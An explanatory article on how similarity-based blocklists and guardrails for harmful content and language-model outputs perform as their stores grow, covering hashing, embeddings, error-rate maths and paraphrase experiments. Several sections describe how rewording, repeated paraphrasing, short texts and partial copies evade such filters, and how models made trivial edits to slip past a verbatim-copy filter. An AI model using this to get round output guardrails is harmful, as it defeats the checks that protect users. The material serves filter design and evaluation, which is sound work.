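# How similarity-based blocklists of known harmful outputs hold up over time

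## How a similarity-based blocklist works

A similarity-based blocklist is a filter that stops any new item that closely resembles one in a store of items already judged harmful. It can screen pictures and videos that people upload, or text that a language model has just written. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, one of the oldest tools of this kind, in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a primer from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Platforms later used similar tools against terrorist propaganda and intimate photographs posted without consent. More recently, developers have built the idea into guardrails, the separate filters that screen what goes into a language model or comes out of it.

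A similarity-based blocklist is appealing because a harmful output that got through once cannot get through again in the same form. Its protection over months and years is harder to judge, because that depends on how closely new harmful material resembles the old and on how the list's growth affects both the list and the people who maintain it.

### From a flag to an entry

The cycle starts when a user, a member of staff or another filter flags an item. Who then decides whether the item is harmful varies widely. StopNCII, a British bank of intimate images, leaves the decision to the person in the picture, who computes a fingerprint (a short code that stands in for the image) on their own device and uploads only that. *Spider-Sense* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, leaves it to a language model. The model admits a candidate attack pattern only if it is more than a stock refusal,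 matches its source, is logically coherent and is general enough to cover more than one scenario.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that works without any human involvement. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, by comparing both the prompt and the model's response with stored examples. When the prompt passes its check but the response is flagged, the prompt becomes a candidate for the store.

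The store usually keeps fingerprints rather than the originals. *Meta Launches New Content Moderation Tool* (Clegg, 2022) describes this as the practice of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body whose members share one store of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Fingerprints are small and quick to search, and they spare the operator from holding material that may be illegal to possess. However, according to Ofcom's primer, nobody knows how to convert a store from one fingerprinting function to another, so an operator who has kept no originals may have to rebuild the store from nothing to use a better function.

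The filter then compares each new output with the store and counts a similarity above a set threshold as a match. How the operator handles a match depends on how far it trusts the entry. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out this step most explicitly, in a rule for platforms that deal with intimate images. The draft separates entries confirmed as abusive by the time of upload from unconfirmed ones. The first match with an unconfirmed entry goes to review. The provider may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. Where the matching is approximate, the next match with that entry after a change of settings goes back to review.

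Under the draft, a provider should also remove an entry once it finds that the content behind it was not abusive. Because approximate matching can flag an innocent picture whose fingerprint is merely close to that of a correct entry, a harmless match counts against the entry only if the two fingerprints are identical. GIFCT has a looser arrangement, in which members who review a match can record in the shared database whether they agree with the entry (Thorley, 2023, *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*).

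### Ways of measuring similarity

The strictest measure of similarity is whether two files are identical. A cryptographic hash function tests this by turning each file into a short code, and even a small change to the file produces an unrelated code. MD5, a common one, gives a code beginning 9e107d9d for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and one beginning e4d909c2 for the same sentence with a full stop. These codes are quick to compute, and in ordinary use two files with the same code are identical.

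A more forgiving idea, for text, is to count shared runs of words. Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997), in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, reduced each page to the set of all its runs of *w* consecutive words, which they called shingles, after discarding formatting and capital letters. If two texts have the shingle sets A and B, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of shingles that the texts share divided by the number that occur in either.

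A small edit lowers a word-overlap score much more in a short text than in a long one. Suppose a blocklist entry is the blackmail message "Send the money by Friday or we will post your private photos." It has twelve words, which form eleven two-word shingles. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" replaces two of them, so the two versions share nine shingles out of thirteen, a similarity of 0.69. The same one-word change in a 500-word text would leave the score at about 0.99.

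Similarity thresholds and the units of text compared vary between projects. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a collection of Somali web pages in which two documents counted as duplicates at a similarity of 0.80, measured on three-word shingles. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.95, measured on runs of seven characters. Both projects were removing duplicates from training data rather than blocking harmful outputs, but a blocklist can use the same calculation. The Beam report's warning that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can all score low also applies to blocklists.

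Neither project compared every text with every other, because that would take far too long. The Somali project gave each document a signature of 64 numbers, split into sixteen bands of four, and ran the exact comparison only on pairs that agreed on at least one whole band. A pair with true similarity *s* reaches the exact comparison with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁴)¹⁶, which is practically certain at a similarity of 0.8 and about 6% at 0.25. A blocklist with this kind of shortcut can miss matches that a full comparison would have found, and an operator who lowers the similarity threshold without retuning the shortcut may catch very few additional matches.

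Two copies of a photograph can look the same but share hardly any data, so image blocklists use perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints designed to give similar codes to images that look alike. Ofcom describes a simplified version that turns the picture grey, shrinks it, lays a five-by-five grid over it, and writes 1 or 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. The example picture yields 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Suppose a copy carries a small logo in one corner that changes the last group to 11000. The Hamming distance, which is the number of positions that differ, is then two out of 25. Simple working versions use 64 bits.

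These codes are designed to still match after a picture changes file format, loses some quality, or gains a small watermark. However, they compare whole pictures and don't identify what the pictures show. In Ofcom's example, two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. Text can have approximate fingerprints too, and Thorley reports that GIFCT uses them for PDFs of attackers' manifestos.

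The most tolerant of the common measures works on meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, after training that places texts of similar meaning near each other. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two lists **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

In an invented example with three numbers per text, (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) have a cosine of 12/25, or 0.48. Real lists are much longer. The models tested in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) produce between 768 and 4,096 numbers per text. The score is meant to change very little in response to synonyms or changes in sentence structure, but texts on the same subject can score as similar even when their purposes differ.

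### The threshold and the error rates

A harmless rewording of the blackmail message can score higher than a harmful one. The threat "Pay up by Friday or your private photos go online" shares four two-word shingles with the entry, out of sixteen distinct shingles across both, so its similarity is 0.25. The advice "If they say send the money by Friday or we will post your private photos, call the police" contains all eleven of the entry's shingles and six others, so its similarity is 11/17, or 0.65.

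| Threshold | Reworded threat (0.25) | Advice that quotes the threat (0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | missed | passes |
| 0.50 | missed | false alarm |
| 0.20 | caught | false alarm |

A strict threshold lets the reworded threat through, while a loose one blocks both the threat and the advice. A middle setting is worse than either because it blocks the advice and lets the threat through. This measure compares wording, and the advice repeats the threat's original wording. An embedding would probably score the reworded threat much higher, but the advice might well still score high too because it is about the same thing. Real collections seldom behave this badly. Harmful items mostly score above harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, and within that overlap, loosening the threshold to catch more harmful items also blocks more harmless ones.

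Four quantities describe how well a filter works. Prevalence is the share of items the filter sees that are harmful. The catch rate, often called recall in the literature, is the share of harmful outputs that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. According to Thorley, exact hashes have very high precision and low recall, and approximate hashes trade some precision for more recall.

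Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful, depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. Chang and colleagues report that their guardrail detected 93.9% of jailbreak attempts against one model and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. They tested it on more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts and about 1,000 harmless ones, which implies a precision of about 99%. If the same filter, with the same two rates, received 10,000 prompts of which only 100 were harmful, it would catch about 94 of those and wrongly flag about 158 harmless ones, so its precision would fall to about 37%.

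The catch rate has a different weakness, because nobody sees the misses. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) therefore suggests that reviewers also look at content the filter did not flag, which they can find through user reports, complaints and sampling. The guidance counts an item as a false negative only if the technology, as currently configured, was meant to detect it. That is reasonable for judging a matching tool, but it means that a new kind of harmful image, unlike anything in the store, need not count as an error. The catch rate defined above does count such an image as a miss, so it could come to differ greatly from a rate based on Ofcom's definition as harmful material changes.

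In the same guidance, Ofcom expects a larger share of matches to need a human decision when a provider sets a loose matching threshold or relies on unconfirmed entries, unless some other technology verifies the content.

### How it differs from a trained classifier

The main alternative is a classifier trained on the same labelled examples. It learns a general boundary between harmful and harmless outputs and doesn't use a list after training, so it can flag outputs that don't resemble any single example. Changing its behaviour requires retraining it.

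The usual argument for a blocklist is that it can be updated faster than a model can be retrained. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts a change to its library of examples at minutes to hours, and retraining at several days to weeks. The system, built at Meta, is a hybrid that fetches the nearest safe and unsafe examples and passes them to a trained model, which makes the decision. The gap has since narrowed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at the security company Sangfor whose retraining is now mostly automated. It adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 with the manual process.

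Still, their procedure starts from at least thirty examples of the new threat and generates about 4,000 training samples from them, whereas a blocklist can act on a single example. This advantage matters most in the situation that *LiSA* (2026) describes, where failures are rare and surface through occasional user reports, and repeated retraining is often impractical.

A blocklist is also easier to correct. When it blocks something, the operator can find the entry that matched and delete it if it is wrong. This advantage is smaller if the list stores only fingerprints, because a reviewer can't see the original and may be unable to tell whether the match was genuine.

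Whatever its settings, the filter can stop only outputs that resemble its entries. Ming and colleagues object that systems that store past attacks must encounter an attack before they can store it, and that they generalise weakly to variants. They make this point in passing, about rivals to their own system, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

Galinkin and Sablotny ran one of the few direct comparisons between similarity lookup and trained classifiers, on about 17,000 prompts of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Looking up the single nearest stored prompt by cosine similarity missed 12.0% of the jailbreaks and falsely flagged 3.1% of the other prompts. A neural network trained on the same embeddings missed 13.1% and falsely flagged 2.4%. Their best classifier by overall score, which used different embeddings, missed 21.9% and falsely flagged 0.9%. Each method with fewer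 misses had more false flags, so these results don't show that one is better. The store also held harmless prompts, which could prevent a false flag by being the closer match, whereas a pure blocklist has none. More importantly, the test prompts came from the same collections as the stored ones, so the results are evidence of how a filter performs when it is new but tell us little about how it performs a year or more later.

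Three questions about the later years need evidence. The first is whether a match survives rewording, since people who want harmful material to get through will alter it and a language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. The second is whether a larger store catches more new harm or only more copies of the old. The third is how fast, as the store grows, more harmless outputs happen to fall near an entry and the people who check the matches have more work to do.

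## What probability theory predicts as the store grows

Each new entry gives a harmless output one more chance to match by accident, so a larger store raises the false-positive rate even when every entry is correct. New entries should also catch more harmful outputs, but theory predicts that they add less and less, because the store already holds the common kinds.

### The chance of an accidental match

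Let *p* be the chance that a harmless output matches one particular entry at the current threshold. The chance that it does not match that entry is 1 − *p*. If the store has *N* entries, all with the same *p* and all independent of one another, the chance that the output matches none of them is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that it matches at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

This rule is standard in biometrics, where the harmless output corresponds to a stranger's face or eye and the store to a database of enrolled people. In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, John Daugman considers a device that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 when it compares each with a single enrolled person. When the same device searches a whole database, the chance that it falsely matches a stranger to at least one person is 18% with 200 people enrolled, 86% with 2,000 and 99.995%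 with 10,000.

While *N* × *p* is well below 1, the formula gives almost exactly *N* × *p*, so doubling the store doubles the false-positive rate. The rate later grows more slowly, because an output that matches several entries is still flagged only once. The figures below are for a blocklist whose entries each match one harmless output in a million.

| Entries | Chance of a false match when *p* is 1 in a million | *p* needed to hold the chance at 1% |
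|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |

An operator can lower *p* by tightening the threshold, and in the best case a small change is enough. In an idealized 64-bit image fingerprint, each bit is equally likely to match or differ between two unrelated pictures, independently of the other bits. The two fingerprints then differ in 32 bits on average. The chance that they differ in 13 or fewer is about 1 in a million, and for 10 or fewer it is about 1 in 100 million. By lowering the threshold from 13 bits to 10, the operator could let the store grow from 10,000 entries to a million and keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

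The bits in real fingerprints are not independent, because neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be similarly bright and so tend to produce matching bits. If a 64-bit code behaved like one with only 32 independent bits, two unrelated codes would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of differing in at most 6 of the 32, a slightly stricter threshold than 13 in 64. A store of 10,000 entries would then flag more than 90% of harmless pictures.

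### Evidence from iris and face searches

Iris recognition is close to the best case. Daugman's method turns each iris into a code of 2,048 bits and counts two codes as a match if few enough bits disagree. The bits are correlated, but Daugman calculates in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* that they still hold as much randomness as about 245 tosses of a fair coin. That model predicts *p* at every threshold, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured *p* in tests of up to 1.2 trillion comparisons. With 36% of bits allowed to disagree, the model predicted one false match in 24,000 comparisons and NIST measured one in 25,000. At 30%, the prediction was one in 1.1 billion and the measurement was one in 2 billion. At 28%, the model underestimated the rate, predicting one in 92 billion when NIST measured one in 40 billion. These results test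 the estimate of *p*, which is the harder part to get right, but they don't test the growth rule.

Tightening the iris threshold by one percentage point cuts *p* nearly tenfold. According to *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, a border system in the United Arab Emirates could make 3 billion comparisons a day without false matches because its software requires a closer match as the database grows. Daugman adds that *p* can fall by a factor of 10,000 or more before the share of missed genuine matches doubles.

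Tightening the match threshold can cause many more misses, even for irises. With both eyes on file for each of 500,000 people, cutting one algorithm's false positives from 1% of searches to 0.1% raised its misses only from 0.51% to 0.61%, according to NIST results updated in May 2026. With a single eye, misses rose from 1.2% to 11.3%. A short text or a simple image fingerprint contains far less information than two irises, so the single-eye figure may be the better guide for a blocklist.

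Face searches are more like blocklist matching, because unrelated faces can look very alike. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) searched a gallery of 26.1 million photographs of about 12 million people. When a person reviewed the candidates and no threshold applied, growth increased errors only slightly. The most accurate algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches among 640,000 people and in 0.31% among 12 million. A blocklist needs a threshold, though, and the results with one were much worse. When NIST allowed only one search in 1,000 for an absent person to return anyone, the best algorithm missed 7.9% of the people who were in the gallery, and all but two of the algorithms compared missed more than 10%.

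The misses rose steeply because two groups of scores overlapped. Old or poor photographs of the right person scored low, while twins, lookalikes and people enrolled under two names scored high. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, still lists twins, siblings and mislabelled identities as the causes of high false scores among 12 million people. For a blocklist, the advice that quotes a blackmail threat is a lookalike, because it resembles a harmful output without being one.

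However, a good matcher can remain accurate when its gallery grows a hundredfold. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated airport checks with the false-positive rate fixed at one search in 3,333. As the gallery grew from 420 people to 42,000, miss rates often tripled, but the algorithm that did best at the larger size missed only 0.43% of travellers, up from 0.18%. For text, one experiment measured the loss of detection directly, using a store of 15 million items.

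*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) tested the growth rule more directly. It measured one-to-one false matches on photographs from a set of about 13,000 people, used them to predict the false matches in searches of larger galleries, and then ran those searches. The rule somewhat overestimated the false matches but got the relative differences between men and women very nearly right. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) supports the rule's use of a fixed *p*, since it found that one-to-one error rates did not change systematically as the gallery grew.

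The false-positive rate does not always rise as the store grows. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* notes that some face-search algorithms adjust the highest scores between different people to keep the false-positive rate constant as the gallery grows. A blocklist could adjust its scores too, but it would probably miss more matches, much as it would with a tighter threshold.

Larger galleries also produce more convincing mistakes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, took the most similar wrong face from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 photographs and put it in a police-style line-up. The larger the gallery, the more often witnesses picked the innocent person, and the more confident they were in the mistake. The effect could be smaller for people reviewing blocklist matches, because they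 may have both items on the screen, while the witnesses worked from memory. Still, a harmless output's closest match will tend to be more similar to it in a large store than in a small one.

### From error rates to daily flags

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 80% of the harmful ones. If the store has 1,000 entries and *p* is one in a million, the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The filter then flags 80 harmful outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones each day, so roughly one flag in fourteen is correct. The same calculation for larger stores gives the following.

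| Entries | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 9,900 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | 632,000 | 0.01% |

Keeping the catch rate at 80% slightly understates the precision of the larger stores, because some of the added entries should catch harmful outputs that smaller stores miss. But only 20 harmful outputs a day get through at that rate. Even if the store of 10,000 entries caught all of them, its precision would still be only about 1%.

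For half of the flags to be right, the filter could raise only 80 false flags a day, a false-positive rate of 0.008%. With a million entries, *p* would have to be about 1 in 12.5 billion. That is demanding, but face recognition has come close. In the 2019 face test, NIST calculated a rate of roughly 1 in 10 billion at the point where the best algorithm's misses began to climb quickly. However, that algorithm was comparing fairly well-controlled portraits, where the pose and lighting vary much less than the wording of two threats.

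The number of false matches depends on traffic as much as on the size of the store. As long as false matches are rare, their expected number is the number of harmless outputs times the number of entries times *p*. If both the traffic and the store double, false flags roughly quadruple. In the example above, each new entry adds about one false flag a day, so whether an entry is worth adding depends on how often that kind of harm will recur.

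### How much new harm a larger store catches

Call two harmful outputs the same type if a stored copy of one would catch the other. A filter can then catch only types that are already in its store, and the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next harmful output belongs to a type that nobody has recorded. It takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If the operator has recorded *n* harmful outputs, repeats included, and *n*₁ types have turned up exactly once, then

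chance that the next one is of an unseen type ≈ *n*₁ / *n*.

Suppose the store holds 1,000 examples, and 300 of them are the only examples of their types. The estimate is then 300/1,000, or 30%, so a filter that never missed a recorded type would catch only about 70% of new harmful outputs.

Of the 1,000 examples in the collection, 700 share a type with at least one other example. The remaining 300 are each the only example of their type, so any of them would have been of a new type if it had arrived last. If the next output comes from the same source as the others, the chance that its type is new should therefore be about 30%.

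The estimate of unseen harm depends on counting repeats, which a blocklist easily loses. If the store keeps one entry for each type and discards the copies it blocks, every type appears once and the estimate is 100%, which is plainly wrong. Keeping a tally of confirmed matches for each entry solves this. A bias that is harder to remove arises because the filter detects repeats of known types by itself, while a new type enters the record only if a person or another filter detects it. New types are therefore underrepresented, and the estimate is likely to be too low.

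Returns diminish because the common types enter the store early. In an invented example, half of all harmful outputs belong to 100 equally common types, and the other half are spread evenly over a million rare types. After 10,000 recorded examples, the operator would have seen practically all of the common types, and about 4,975 of the rare ones exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next harmful output is of an unseen type would be 49.75%, which is also the true value in this example.

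The next table shows how such a store would perform on the same daily traffic as before. The store keeps one entry per type, *p* is one in a million, and the filter catches every output of a recorded type.

| Harmful examples recorded | Entries | Harmful outputs caught, out of 100 a day | Harmless outputs flagged a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 50 | 5,100 |
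| 100,000 | 49,000 | 52 | 48,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 394,000 | 70 | 325,000 |

As the store grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the filter gains fewer than three catches a day and about 47,000 false flags. Each rare type makes up one in two million harmful outputs, so at 100 harmful outputs a day, its entry would catch something about once every 55 years on average. The catch rate picks up in the last row, but only because the store by then includes a large share of the rare types.

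How closely a real blocklist follows this pattern depends on how long its tail is. A modest store can catch nearly all of the pictures people send if most are copies of the same few hundred, but when a language model writes a new text every time, almost every output may be a separate type. A looser threshold merges neighbouring types and shortens the tail, but it also raises *p* for every entry.

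### Where the assumptions fail

The growth formula treats entries as independent, but entries in a real store often overlap. Ten copies of one threat with different deadlines will tend to match the same harmless outputs, so the formula predicts too many false flags. In the extreme case, a million entries that form 10,000 groups of 100 near-copies behave like 10,000 entries, and the false-positive rate is about 1%, not the 63% that the formula gives. Overlap may be one reason the rule's predictions were too high in Drozdowski and colleagues' test, and a test on email contradicted the independence assumption more directly. Near-copies also add little coverage, so a store's size alone is a poor measure of its errors or its coverage.

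Merging the near-copies is the obvious remedy, but an operator who does so automatically could also discard entries that are not duplicates. Comparing every entry with every other involves *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which grows roughly with the square of the store's size. By Daugman's calculation, when *p* is one in a million, a collection of only 1,177 unrelated items is more likely than not to contain at least one accidental match.

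Entries also differ in how often they match harmless outputs. Daugman and Downing (2015), in *Searching for doppelgängers*, used 100 billion comparisons to look for irises that are unusually prone to false matches, and found meaningful deviations in fewer than 1% of eyes. The same can't be assumed for text, because an entry made up mostly of stock phrases, or one that a reviewer confirmed by mistake, can match a great many harmless outputs. Suppose that 9,990 entries each match one harmless output in a million and ten others each match one in a thousand. The false-positive rate is then about 2%, but an operator who estimates *p* from a typical entry would predict only 1%. Deleting those ten entries would halve the actual rate.

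Harmless outputs cluster as well, which can make the prediction too high or too low. Suppose 1% of harmless outputs are advice for blackmail victims, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given entry, and no other harmless output matches. The average *p* is still one in a million. With 10,000 entries, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 1.0%, but the true rate is 0.63%. With a million entries, the formula gives 63%, but the true rate is only 1%. The formula therefore overestimates the total, but it doesn't show that the smaller store blocks 63% of the advice and the larger one blocks practically all of it. If the operator measures *p* on ordinary traffic that happens to contain no such advice, the formula underestimates the total instead.

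NIST gives a version of the rule for this situation. If the store has *n*ⱼ entries of kind *j*, and an output of kind *i* matches each of them with probability *p*ᵢⱼ, the output's chance of a false match is roughly the sum of *n*ⱼ × *p*ᵢⱼ over all the kinds, as long as that sum is small. The mix of entries in the store can therefore affect the false-match rate more than the accuracy of single comparisons does. In the face searches by Drozdowski and colleagues, women were almost four times as likely as men to match a stranger of their own sex in one-to-one comparisons, but men had the higher false-match rate when 90% of the gallery was male. By the same logic, a blocklist that fills up with entries about one subject will make most of its mistakes on harmless outputs about that subject.

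Adversaries mainly affect the coverage estimate. Good-Turing assumes that the next harmful output comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, but people whose material is blocked have a reason to change what they produce. In the example with 30% unseen, the unseen share rises to 44% if a fifth of the outputs that would have repeated a known type are of a new type instead. The estimate therefore overstates future catches, and the error is larger when people adapt faster.

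Their effect on false positives is indirect. An entry for a type that nobody sends any more no longer catches anything harmful but still matches harmless outputs at the same rate, so a store that never drops entries becomes less precise. An operator might also loosen the threshold to catch altered copies, which raises *p* for every entry. With a million of the idealised 64-bit fingerprints, allowing 13 differing bits instead of 10 would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to about 61%.

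## Experiments on reworded text

To test whether a match survives rewording, researchers store a text, reword it, and check whether a search with the new version still finds the original. Most of these experiments come from related fields, such as detecting plagiarism, machine-written text and repeated false claims. The stored texts are therefore seldom harmful, but the matching step is the same as in a blocklist.

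### Near-copies that pass an exact match

The strictest text filters look for identical runs of words. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one to stop language models from reproducing their training data. Whenever a model was about to complete a run of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that occurred at least ten times in the training data, the filter made it pick a different token, so no such run could appear in the output.

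The filter made the outputs much less similar to the training data overall, but some were still obvious copies. The models would make a trivial change where the filter forced one and then continue with the original text, without being prompted to evade the filter. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a commercial filter that blocked overlaps of about 150 characters, and near-copies got past that too.

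To estimate how much exact matching overlooks, Ippolito and colleagues also examined the models' unfiltered output. They counted a passage as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of shared word sequences. In the worst case, this test found twice as many copied passages as exact matching did. That factor is approximate because the BLEU cutoff includes some passages that a reader would not call copies and misses some that a reader would. Checking for shorter runs of matching words would catch more near-copies but also block common phrases.

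### Matching paraphrases to stored originals

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) reported the fullest experiment on looser matching in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They wanted a company to be able to recognise its own language model's text even after someone had paraphrased it. The company would store every output and compare suspect text with the whole store. A blocklist works the same way but stores only outputs judged harmful.

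If **y** is the embedding of the suspect text and **e**₁ to **e**ₙ are the embeddings of the *N* entries, the text's score is its cosine similarity to the closest entry:

score = max over *i* from 1 to *N* of cos(**y**, **e**ᵢ).

An unaltered copy always scores 1.

The study compared two ways of searching. One used P-SP, an embedding model trained on pairs of paraphrases. Human paraphrases of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored only 0.09. The other used BM25, a long-established search formula that ranks entries by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scores have no fixed scale, so the researchers took the top-ranked entry and calculated its word overlap with the suspect text:

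overlap = 2 × (words in common) / (words in one text + words in the other).

This measure ignores word order, so it tolerates rewording better than shingles do. The reworded blackmail threat from earlier, "Pay up by Friday or your private photos go online", has ten words and shares six of them with the twelve-word entry. Its overlap is 12/22, or 0.55, compared with a shingle similarity of 0.25. The advice that quotes the threat still scores higher, at 24/30, or 0.80, so comparing single words doesn't solve the problem of harmless lookalikes.

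For the main comparison, three language models wrote answers of about 300 tokens to 3,000 questions. The researchers then reworded the answers with an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model they had built. They set the threshold so that only 1% of human-written answers to the same questions matched an entry. The table gives the catch rates for answers by GPT-2, one of the three models, after the heaviest rewording.

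| Store | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers from GPT-2 | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| 9,000 answers from all three models | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| 3,000 answers from GPT-2 and 43,000 other chatbot responses | 97.5% | 84.8% |

Both methods did far better than the detectors that look for statistical signs of machine writing. One of those, DetectGPT, caught 7.6% of the same reworded answers.

The store of 9,000 entries was harder to search than the one with 46,000, probably because it held three answers to every question. How similar the entries are can therefore matter more than their number. Adding the other two models' answers lowered the embeddings' score by twelve points and BM25's by fewer than three.

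That difference helps explain why word overlap worked better than embeddings. A paraphrase tends to keep the names, figures and technical terms of its original, while a separate answer to the same question often uses different ones. The embeddings of all answers to a question are fairly close together, so the threshold has to be high enough to exclude the human answers, and some paraphrases fall below it.

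BM25, which measures word overlap, did not always outperform embeddings. When the models continued Wikipedia passages instead of answering questions, BM25 caught 98.0% of GPT-2's heavily reworded text and the embeddings caught 81.5%. For the more capable GPT-3.5, BM25 caught only 37.4% and the embeddings 49.5%. The cause of this drop is unclear. The paraphrases of GPT-3.5's text were somewhat less faithful, but the difference looks too small to explain it.

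### What a larger store costs

Krishna and colleagues also measured how detection changes as the store grows. A language model trained on either books or Wikipedia generated the stored passages, and they used BM25 to search for paraphrases of 2,000 of them.

| Entries | Books | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

As the store grew, the researchers had to raise the similarity threshold to hold the false-positive rate at 1%, so paraphrases that scored between the old threshold and the new one were missed. Keeping the old threshold would have avoided those misses, but by the growth formula the false-positive rate would have risen to about 14%.

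The researchers call the loss small, which is fair for books, where misses rose from 1.7% to 2.7%, but on Wikipedia misses almost doubled, from 10.0% to 19.6%. They acknowledge that a store may fill up with similar entries on popular topics, which they call "semantic collisions". A blocklist could be especially prone to this if people keep trying to produce the same few kinds of harmful material. But 15 million entries would be a very large blocklist, so many operators would be working at the smaller, easier end of this range.

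The 1% rate is also lenient, as the researchers say themselves, and a stricter limit would push the catch rates down further.

A newer experiment on document search shows a steeper decline. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the same 500 questions to several search systems while the collection grew from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The documents needed to answer the questions were there from the start. Answer scores fell from 74.7 to 50.5 with BM25 and from 58.1 to 29.9 with embeddings. This is only an analogy, because the scores rate answers that a language model wrote from the top five passages, and the questions weren't paraphrases. The decline also had a different cause, since a growing number of irrelevant passages competed for the five places and there was no threshold to raise.

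### Why short texts are harder to match

Text length affected detection more than the size of the store did. Krishna and colleagues cut their paraphrases to various lengths and searched a store of 2 million passages with BM25. They caught fewer than 25% of the paraphrases that were 20 tokens long. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens (very roughly 40 English words).

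A short text contains few distinctive words, and rewording can easily remove most of them. The remaining words are likely to occur in many unrelated entries. The blackmail message has only twelve words, so a reworded version would fall in the length range where this method did worst. Many threats, insults and scam messages are about as short.

Long texts can cause a similar problem when only part of the text comes from an entry. With the same store of 2 million, the catch rate was 98.2% for complete paraphrases of book passages, but between 56% and 73% for texts that contained only half of a paraphrase, sometimes joined to other material. For partial copies with no rewording, the rate was between 86% and 95%.

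Two later tests on short texts had better results, but neither measured false alarms. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a fast search tool for very large text collections. In its test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reworded sentences of 20 to 50 words, and BM25 identified the right source document in 82.8% of cases. The collection had only 10,000 documents, and every sentence came from one of them, so the test didn't show whether BM25 could recognise text with no source in the collection, as a blocklist must.

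Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, used a collection of 14,231 fact-checked claims, which resembles a blocklist more closely. They took posts of about 42 words that repeated those claims, edited them in the ways that ordinary users do, and measured how far the correct entry fell in the ranking. Rewriting by a language model lowered BM25's score by less than one point, spelling mistakes lowered it by about 15, and some changes of dialect lowered it by between 5 and 9. One large embedding model lost no more than 2.9 points under any of the fourteen kinds of edit, though several smaller ones lost more than 10 under some. A strong embedding model may therefore be the safer choice for short, informal text, even though word overlap did better on long answers.

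### Harmful text with no stored original

In all these matching tests, the store contained the original text. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, the stored texts were answers to ordinary questions and passages in the style of books and encyclopedias. A single paraphrasing model reworded each text once. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), repeated rewording reduced the same detector's accuracy to close to 50%.

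Some of the missed paraphrases may have lost the harmful part of the original, in which case a filter should let them through. Three professional teachers and editors compared 60 originals with their paraphrases and rated 81% of the pairs as equivalent or nearly equivalent. For the paraphrases that changed the most words, the figure was 70%.

A more serious limit is that the study treated independent writing on the same subject as harmless. The researchers set the threshold so that 99% of human answers to the same questions fell below it. That makes sense for a company that wants to know whether its own model wrote something, but a blocklist operator often wants independent writing on the same subject to match. If two people separately ask a language model how to commit the same crime, the second answer is just as harmful as the first, even though it isn't a paraphrase.

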